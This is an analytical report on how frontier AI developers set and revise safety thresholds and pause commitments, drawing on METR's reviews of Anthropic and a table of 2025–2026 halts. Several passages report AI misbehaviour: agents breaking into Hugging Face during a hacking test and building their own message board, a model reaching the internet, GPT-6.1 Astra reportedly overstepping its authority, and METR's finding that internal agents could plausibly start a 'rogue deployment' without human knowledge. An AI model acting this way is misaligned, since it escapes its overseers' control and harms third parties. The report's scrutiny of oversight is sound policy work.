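States promise to restrain themselves, and these promises resemble a developer's pledge more closely than threats do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't "trample" them if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. If the adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain this advantage and want to use it, a credible promise would be hard to make. If they were uncertain, some reassurance might keep them from starting a preventive war. A developer's pledge has to do more than reassure people, because reassurance doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

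## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

Under most frontier safety frameworks, the developer decides, using a definition that leaves much to its judgment. Karnofsky quoted Google's 2024 threshold for biology, a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", compared with other means. Applying this threshold requires deciding how much help is significant and how much a non-expert could have achieved with textbooks and a search engine.

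The developer then needs tests. In 2024, developers mostly used fairly easy ones, such as asking a model questions about chemical and biological weapons. A model that does badly on these is far from the threshold on almost any reading of the definition. But easy tests stop being informative once models pass them, because a model that does well may still be unable to guide an amateur through the laboratory work. Karnofsky wanted developers to prepare "limit evals", the hardest tests they could run in practice. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.

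Even a limit eval needs interpretation. Suppose 20 amateurs attempt the safe task with the model's help and 20 attempt it without. Six succeed with the model and two without it, so the success rate rises from 10 to 30 percent. With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from about −4 to +44 percentage points. The model may be useless or extremely dangerous, and the developer has to decide which possibility to act on.

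Anthropic's February 2026 policy distinguishes "novel" from "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, so someone may also have to decide whether a modified version of a known pathogen is novel. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections when it reaches these thresholds. ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, includes stronger security and filters for dangerous requests. These protections are already in place, so declaring that a threshold had been crossed would commit Anthropic to little new.

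### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

A developer has more reason to avoid declaring that a threshold has been crossed when the required response is burdensome. Anthropic gave this as one justification for rewriting its policy. Williams and Freund report that the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that its models had reached them, which could have misled the public about the risk. They add that using the old policy's escape clause would have created a similar problem, because Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

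This incentive can affect the result even if nobody lies. Suppose a model is so close to the threshold that each of five reasonable tests has an independent 50 percent chance of indicating a crossing. A developer would declare a crossing about 3 percent of the time if it required all five tests to indicate one, and about 97 percent of the time if it required only one test to do so.

Some developers have treated a threshold as reached because they couldn't rule it out. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on roughly this basis in May 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, and it designated the model Critical in September. Karnofsky recommended a similar approach for limit evals, the hardest tests that are practical to run. If a model does well on one, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks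 the dangerous ability, so the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

In the trial with 40 amateurs, a developer that waits for proof of danger would conclude that the threshold had not been crossed, while one that has to rule out danger would conclude that it had. The second rule also gives the developer a reason to fund a much larger trial, which might clear the model if it is in fact harmless. Under the first rule, a small, inconclusive trial lets the developer continue its work.

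A developer will probably agree to treat inconclusive tests as a crossing only while the required response is bearable. Anthropic could add its safeguards and keep selling the model. If an inconclusive test meant an indefinite halt, the developer would still have an incentive to avoid declaring a crossing, and would argue about what counts as ruling one out. Outsiders also learn little about how dangerous a model is from a crossing declared out of caution.

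### Thresholds that move

As models pass the easier tests, developers have to rely on weaker kinds of evidence. Anthropic has reported that its models were near the maximum score on its tests of AI research ability. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about risk. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also noted that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic hadn't published.

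In the same month, Anthropic dropped one of its two thresholds for AI research. A model would have reached the lower threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company, and Anthropic would then have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The higher threshold was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic kept only the higher one, which it now defines as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. When a model reaches it, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, which it says are not "hard commitments".

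The new threshold may still be the better measure. METR had criticised the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. A threshold based on replacing a junior researcher has the same weakness. But Anthropic also reduced what it had to do in response to the result.

The required safeguards changed as well. Anthropic's earlier policies referred to ASL-4 standards for more capable models but never defined them clearly. The new policy drops them. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry protect model weights from theft by states. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explaining why. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguards already in place.

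### Thresholds written in hindsight

Retroactive if-then commitments are one proposed response to moving thresholds. Developers would act as if they had written commitments several years ago and now had to follow them. Someone writing in 2020 might have said that development should pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. Supporters of the proposal say that models have now done such things, or come close. They want developers to pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the developers have put them in place. They think a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop, even if it's unclear whether it has reached the old threshold.

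Many early thresholds were arguably badly chosen. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2024 that companies had published theirs with little explanation of how they chose them, and that further analysis might undermine the ones he proposed. He also wanted a threshold to mark an ability that could cause enormous damage and would be hard to make safe. A model that deceives its testers in an artificial experiment may not have such an ability.

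Hindsight makes both arguments unreliable. Anyone writing the 2020 commitment today knows what models can do and can choose a threshold they have already crossed. But a developer that discovers a flaw in a threshold just as its models approach it also deserves suspicion. Developers could partly address this by continuing to report results against any threshold they replace. For instance, Anthropic could say whether its latest model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, so that readers could see whether the new definition had hidden the fact that a model crossed the old threshold.

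### Has AI research doubled in speed?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read a private version, which, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

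In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and said that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

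This is some evidence against Karnofsky's hope that developers would report risks more honestly once a report couldn't force them to halt. Anthropic had already dropped its pause commitment, and the public version was still more reassuring than the private one. But the difference was small, the true figure was uncertain, and Anthropic may have withheld details mainly to keep them from competitors.

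METR then made its own estimate for October. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. METR's main statistical estimate was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It came from an index that combines many benchmarks, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released.

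People who accept METR's estimate could still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the threshold refers to progress in 2018–2024 and METR compared against a later period. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in 2018–2024. If it rose by 8 a year in METR's comparison period, doubling that pace gives 16, or 1.6 times the 2018–2024 pace. If it rose by 12 a year, doubling gives 24, or 2.4 times the 2018–2024 pace. METR warned that progress before late 2025 might have been unusually slow.

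They could also disagree about what to count. The threshold describes what a model can do, so one could argue that faster progress from hiring or other causes shouldn't count towards it. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

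### Outside evaluators

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had unusually good access. Brinsa writes that Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and worked from records and interviews. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

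METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say where redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But readers still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

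Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. This reason is serious because publishing the evidence could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But it also lets a developer withhold more as its research becomes more dangerous. A regulator that could read the full report in confidence would partly solve this problem.

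METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free use of their models. It still needs their permission to examine their internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. A company that disliked such findings could decline to take part next time.

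METR's review of the July models also came late, on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it was assessing. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models, one in August to September and another in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the July models had been dangerous, an outside review in November would have come too late to stop Anthropic from using them to build the next ones.

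Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, could give a much earlier warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Anthropic committed to accepting them whatever its rivals did. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. McCandlish described METR's August–October review as separate from this commitment.

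An evaluator who sees test results as they arrive could notice if a developer ignored an alarming one or kept testing until it got a reassuring one. But access alone doesn't let the evaluator stop the developer from continuing. An evaluator's value will depend heavily on whether they can take a disagreement to a regulator or the public without the developer's consent.

Amodei wants the government to have the power to block releases, training and internal use when a model poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government this power, but doubts that disputed judgements can be avoided while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still rather have a government make those judgements than have a company assess the risks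 of its own work.

### Triggers that need less judgement

Tests for dangerous capabilities are at least meant to measure what people are worried about. The alternatives are usually easier to measure but less closely tied to the danger.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches, a critical commentary, points out that their post included no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

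Perplexity is one number that such a limit could use. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. An outsider could calculate it on a fixed set of texts with little computing power. But further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Someone would also have to decide what perplexity to set as the limit.

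Monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, is closer than capability to what a limit on superintelligence is meant to protect. There is a good case for checking it first, because a model that nobody can supervise may be more dangerous than a more capable model that people can supervise. But monitorability is harder to measure, and a developer judging its own model would have the same incentive to be generous.

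Caps on computing power don't require anyone to judge the model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting how much of a company's computing power goes into making models more capable. The company would log every job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long, then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of computing power to 20 percent, while serving customers takes up 51 percent. They concede that a company under pressure could get around the basic version, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

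Under a cap, nobody has to declare that a threshold has been crossed, so a developer gains nothing by avoiding that declaration, but it can gain by labelling capabilities research as safety research. Suppose a company uses 20 percent of its computing power for capabilities research, the most its cap allows, and another 15 percent for what it calls safety research. If a third of that safety research makes models more capable, capabilities research actually takes up 25 percent. A cap also restricts work on harmless models, and it may restrict dangerous work too little if researchers learn to make progress with less computing power.

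Amodei proposes a simpler rule: developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anyone can count the days once the period begins, but outsiders still need to know when training ended and what the company used the model for. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or logging which jobs used the new model.

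Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A developer could meet this requirement with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This approach gives developers a reason to invest in safety, because those that make real progress on it can continue. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think this is the wrong way to slow development at present and see more promise in caps on computing power.

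Their disagreement depends partly on how long safety research will take. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, reviewers would have to reject safety cases for years, in a field where experts can reasonably dispute each rejection and every delay is expensive, whereas a cap would need one difficult decision at the start. Amodei believes that companies can make the risks of building AI "very small" with the right choices. If Amodei is right, a cap would delay useful and reasonably safe systems along with dangerous ones.

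Someone would eventually have to decide when to loosen a cap, however, and a safety case would be an obvious thing to ask for.

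## What have developers promised, and what have they withdrawn?

Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The halting clauses in the companies' own policies range from firm promises to statements of what the company might do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve developers. Companies revise these policies often, and the wording in the table comes from the versions that paper compared.

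| Developer | What it said it would do | What weakened the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models, and withdraw released models as a last resort | It could lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | "Halt further development" at its Critical thresholds | It didn't address withdrawing models already in use |
| Meta | Stop development if its safeguards failed | The promise covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario |
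| xAI | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | The risks had to be "material and unjustifiable" |

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz) if its safety procedures fell behind. It dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Stelling and her colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored each policy on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the developer had a clear policy of pausing development until it could meet its own standard for safeguards. The four developers in the table each scored 50 percent on it, the highest score given. The other eight, including Google DeepMind, scored 25 percent or less. These scores are judgements about documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents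 suggest.

OpenAI and xAI also made different promises, despite their equal scores. OpenAI would break its promise if it reached a Critical threshold without adequate safeguards and continued development. xAI could leave a dangerous system running without breaking its promise, because it says only that it "may" shut a system down. The consequences of a breach can restrain a developer only if some action would count as a breach, so the score understates the value of OpenAI's clause.

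Even a firm clause depends on who applies it. OpenAI made its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", although its board could reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the scaling policy made the final decision. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gave that power to its board or the board's risk committee. A board is somewhat independent of the team that wants to launch the model, though its members may care just as much about the company's revenue.

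### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start, though a very narrow one at first. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI itself could help defend against it. The second version of the policy broadened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own contribution, and press the US government to regulate.

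A reader of the 2023 policy could reasonably have expected Anthropic never to use the exception. The later condition would be met whenever a less careful rival was close behind, a common situation in a competitive industry.

Other developers have similar clauses. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI could also judge its safeguards partly by what competitors did. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a provision that lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that from competitors' models. Meta's word "uniquely" has much the same effect, because its promise to stop no longer applies once a rival has released a model that makes the same attack possible.

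These clauses have a sound reason, because a developer that stops while its rivals continue may prevent little harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put developers at a disadvantage to less careful competitors. But relative standards can let every developer's risk rise. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each may accept half a percentage point more risk than the other's latest model carries. If the first model carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the seventh carries 4 percent, and neither developer has broken its policy. A fixed limit of 2 percent would have stopped them after the third model.

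### Quiet revisions

Two developers revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. By August, it had dropped the testing commitment and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement.

Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds vaguer. The threshold had applied to AI that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. In the next version, the company removed the example and compared the pace with "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw the framework with "appropriate governance function".

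Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They point out that a company may simplify a public document without changing what it does internally, or may have learned that its first commitment was badly designed. Outsiders can't tell which without a log of changes and the reasons for them. A developer can also weaken its promise to halt without changing the halting clause, by making the threshold vaguer, which gives it more room to conclude that its model hasn't reached it.

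### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic made its change openly and explained it at length. Until 24 February 2026, it described its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It said it would pause if the safeguards for the next capability level weren't ready in time. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language.

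The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its unilateral commitments are fairly modest, such as keeping its existing protections. It now presents many stronger safeguards as recommendations to the industry. One is that developers should provide a "strong argument", at certain capability thresholds, that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to "strive to advance" these recommendations, but does not promise to follow them if other developers don't.

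According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors didn't have similar ones. They say the new policy starts with weaker safeguards, and that Anthropic will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks such a lead.

If its rivals are careless and close behind, Anthropic could end up with the same safeguards under its old and new policies. But under the old policy, it would have had to invoke an exception and defend that decision. Now it can continue without one, so critics have no single moment at which to object.

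The policies differ more when Anthropic has a modest lead. If it reached a threshold six months before anyone else, the old policy would probably have required it to pause, because no rival would have been about to pass the threshold. The new policy requires it to do more than its competitors only if six months counts as a clear lead, which Anthropic decides. Zvi objects that the company is now willing to reach the thresholds first. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it still makes on its own.

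Anthropic replaced the promise to pause mainly with promises to disclose. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal models that it thinks pose significantly greater risks. The report must explain why the company decided to continue. If the explanation relies partly on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve the report.

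Anthropic has to obtain an outside review of a report only if it considers the report "significantly redacted" and the model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. The reviewer then assesses whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions.

The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals such as starting ambitious research projects on security. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it commits to making a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a comparable cost.

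None of this obliges Anthropic to stop. The approval requirement comes closest, since the board or the trust could refuse to approve a report. But the requirement applies when Anthropic argues that it adds little risk, so the company could avoid it by arguing instead that the total risk is acceptable.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky's reasons included the incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold and the futility of stopping alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

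Karnofsky also thought some of the old goals couldn't be met. Anthropic had chosen its safeguards by asking what would make the risk low, without considering whether it could build them in time. For the most dangerous models, that could mean protecting the weights from the best-resourced states, and RAND had written that its highest level of security wasn't currently possible. Karnofsky wanted "ambitious but achievable" goals, like the protections against misuse that Anthropic had managed to build. He worried that a policy demanding large sacrifices for small gains in safety would provoke a backlash and lose credibility.

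Achievable goals are probably better at getting staff to act, but meeting them is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model needs safeguards that would take four years to build, and the roadmap contains only those the company can finish in one. The company could meet every goal on time and still be running a dangerous model. The industry-wide recommendations are supposed to show how much is missing, but Anthropic doesn't have to provide the missing safeguards.

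Karnofsky doesn't rule out a pause by Anthropic alone. He has a private document on the circumstances he thinks would call for one, and may adapt it for publication. But he has very low confidence that he could define those circumstances precisely enough for a commitment, because they depend on the political climate and on who would find the evidence convincing. This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment, but a private list doesn't solve it, because outsiders can't penalise Anthropic for ignoring a condition they have never seen.

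Williams and Freund saw three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They disliked the change at first, but came to think dropping the promise was the best option. They were less worried than other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. Their doubt is a reason to think the change did little harm, but it also suggests the original promise wasn't very credible.

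### Was it ever a commitment?

Some critics, including Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI safety, think Anthropic had never committed itself to anything, because it could amend the policy whenever it liked. Habryka also says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song.

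Zvi reproduces an earlier exchange that shows how people could get this impression. Someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

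His distinction is valid, because a promise can be precise about its trigger and still be easy to revoke. But someone who asks when a company will pause usually wants to know what the company will do, and the policy's text couldn't settle that. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. By April 2026, a prediction market Habryka had set up on the question put the chance near zero.

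The other complaint is that people had relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. If he is right, Anthropic gained some of the benefits before it had to sacrifice anything, like the developer in the time-inconsistency example.

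Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, conceded part of this. He wrote that the policy's first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though he thought the impression that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He disagreed about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that if-then commitments worked so that governments could put them into law.

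Karnofsky, who Habryka says had always been consistent about this, replied that he had expected the policy to change dramatically and would never have agreed that only the details could change. He wants some friction when a company revises its policy, but less than Anthropic faced this time, and he doesn't want people to assume that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He regretted that the original policy had given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

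The promise was at least a weak commitment, because breaking it had consequences for Anthropic. The company spent about a year on the revision and angered people whose opinion it cares about, but this wasn't enough to stop it.

Anthropic's delay in disclosing the proposed change was probably a bigger failing than its right to amend the policy. Thomas recalled that discussion of something like the new policy was widely accessible to staff as early as January 2025. Outsiders could therefore rely on the old promise for a year after some staff had begun to consider replacing it. Publishing the proposal at the start would have warned them without stopping Anthropic from correcting a policy it thought was wrong.

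### Open withdrawal and quiet breach

Even some of the angriest critics, including Zvi and Habryka, preferred what Anthropic did to a quiet breach. Neither of them wanted the company to pause merely because it had once said it would. Zvi wrote that a company that officially breaks its commitments early has more integrity than one that silently breaks them later or rewrites them just before a release. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking a promise.

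Accountability of this kind can backfire if it falls mainly on companies that are open. Suppose a developer would lose 6 by publicly withdrawing a promise. Quietly weakening the wording would lose it 10 if anyone noticed, but the chance of that is only 30 percent. The quiet change has an expected loss of 3, so the developer chooses it. It would choose the open withdrawal only if the chance of being caught were above 60 percent. Comparing successive versions of each framework, as Stelling and colleagues did, raises that chance, and requiring every developer to publish a list of its changes would help.

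Withdrawing a promise openly can also do harm. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds that could trigger a halt, danger might rise slowly, with no single moment setting off an alarm. Zvi expected the change to make other developers less willing to accept losses for the sake of safety. Sam Bowman of Anthropic defended the change as an attempt to find out which firm commitments had the most influence, now that the prospects for policy and coordination looked worse. Habryka answered that a company can't experiment with firm commitments, because a commitment it is only trying out isn't firm. He suggested that Anthropic instead say it was "intending" to do things.

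### Calls for a slower pace

After February, leading developers talked more about slowing down together. OpenAI had raised the idea the previous November in *AI progress and recommendations*, which said that safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI came closer to being able to improve itself. The company added that obviously nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. It didn't say when it would slow its own development.

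In June 2026, Anthropic called for a collective option to pause. This fits the reasoning behind its new policy, since a shared pause wouldn't give a rival the lead. But the option wouldn't oblige Anthropic or anyone else to pause.

The following month, 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies issued a joint letter. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists it among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposal. Employees can't bind their employers by signing a letter. They can make breaking a commitment more damaging to the company if they are willing to resign over it, but a signature alone doesn't show that they are.

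In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow the pace of AI development, and Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Both made definite promises to admit embedded evaluators, but neither committed to a rate of development or a date. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that the companies went on releasing advanced models. Those releases didn't break either man's promises, though they may look hypocritical.

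Altman went further at the UN Security Council the same month. He said that developers shouldn't train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control. As company policy, this would be stricter than any of the clauses that Stelling and colleagues compared, because a developer would have to show before training that it could keep control. But he was describing what developers in general should do, and he didn't specify who would judge the case. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wanted common safety standards and closer cooperation with governments, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*.

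In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improved itself. He thought a good outcome probably required "the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, but he didn't say which of those actions Meta would take first.

The strongest wording came on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future. They called this a commitment that every leading developer should be willing to make. The statement also proposed limits on superintelligence, which developers could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. But to pass each threshold, a developer would have to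 show that its safeguards were adequate.

The sentence about never building superintelligence is easy to believe as a preference, because OpenAI's leaders would presumably suffer too if humans lost control. It is much weaker as a commitment to halt, because OpenAI could keep building as long as it believed that people would stay in control. If it was wrong, it might be too late for anyone to penalise it.

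The proposal contained no numerical limit, though one would be easier to enforce, and Constantin notes that it set no consequence for a developer that broke the rules. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman himself called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

OpenAI has also left itself free to change its mind. In *Our principles*, it says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But it also says it must be ready to update its positions, and promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. That would be more openness than xAI and Google DeepMind showed when they revised their frameworks.

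The November statement included one step that OpenAI would take without waiting for anyone else, which was to publish its models' perplexity over time. The figures could show competitors how quickly OpenAI was advancing, and OpenAI accepted that they were commercially sensitive. In an assurance game, developers need this kind of information about one another before any of them can safely slow down. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI complained that it lacked such information and was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

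## What have developers done when a threshold or warning sign arrived?

Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped or delayed work for safety reasons since 2025, usually for a few weeks and often after a model had done something it shouldn't have. The clearest test of a promise to halt development came in August and September 2026, when OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The table lists that case and seven others. Claude Opus 4 and Mythos are Anthropic models.

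| Case | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | Did an earlier promise require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It couldn't rule out a weapons threshold | Nothing; it added safeguards | No halt | Yes, the safeguards |
| Anthropic: Mythos, 2026 | It thought the model too dangerous for the public | General release | February to June | Unclear |
| OpenAI: a long-running model, July 2026 | Failures during internal use | Staff access | Not disclosed | No |
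| OpenAI: latest models, summer 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical hacking ability | Release, and work below new security standards | 27 days for release; longer for some work | Yes, and arguably a fuller halt |
| OpenAI: most capable models, September 2026 | A model reached the internet | Training and internal use | 11 days | No |
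| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | The model reportedly overstepped its authority in tests | Release | Open-ended when reported | Unclear |
| Anthropic: next model, November 2026 | A new, higher standard of its own | Pretraining | At least six weeks | No |

### When the safeguards were ready

Anthropic didn't have to halt anything for Claude Opus 4 because its ASL-3 safeguards were ready, and it released the model with them in May 2025. OpenAI handled High, the threshold below Critical, similarly. A High model needs safeguards before release, but the company may keep developing it in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out extra protections in June 2025, when its models were approaching High for biology.

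If-then commitments are supposed to work like this, with safeguards ready before anyone has to stop. Neither case shows what the company would have done if the safeguards had been late.

Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and that Amodei wrote on X in October that this had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, this delay set its developer back more than any other in the table. The evidence is his own account, written months later. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause in the month the delay began, so it's hard to say which policy, if any, required the delay. Although Anthropic withheld the model from the public, an unauthorised group got access on the day the company announced it.

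### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. During the test, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers later found that the agents had built their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

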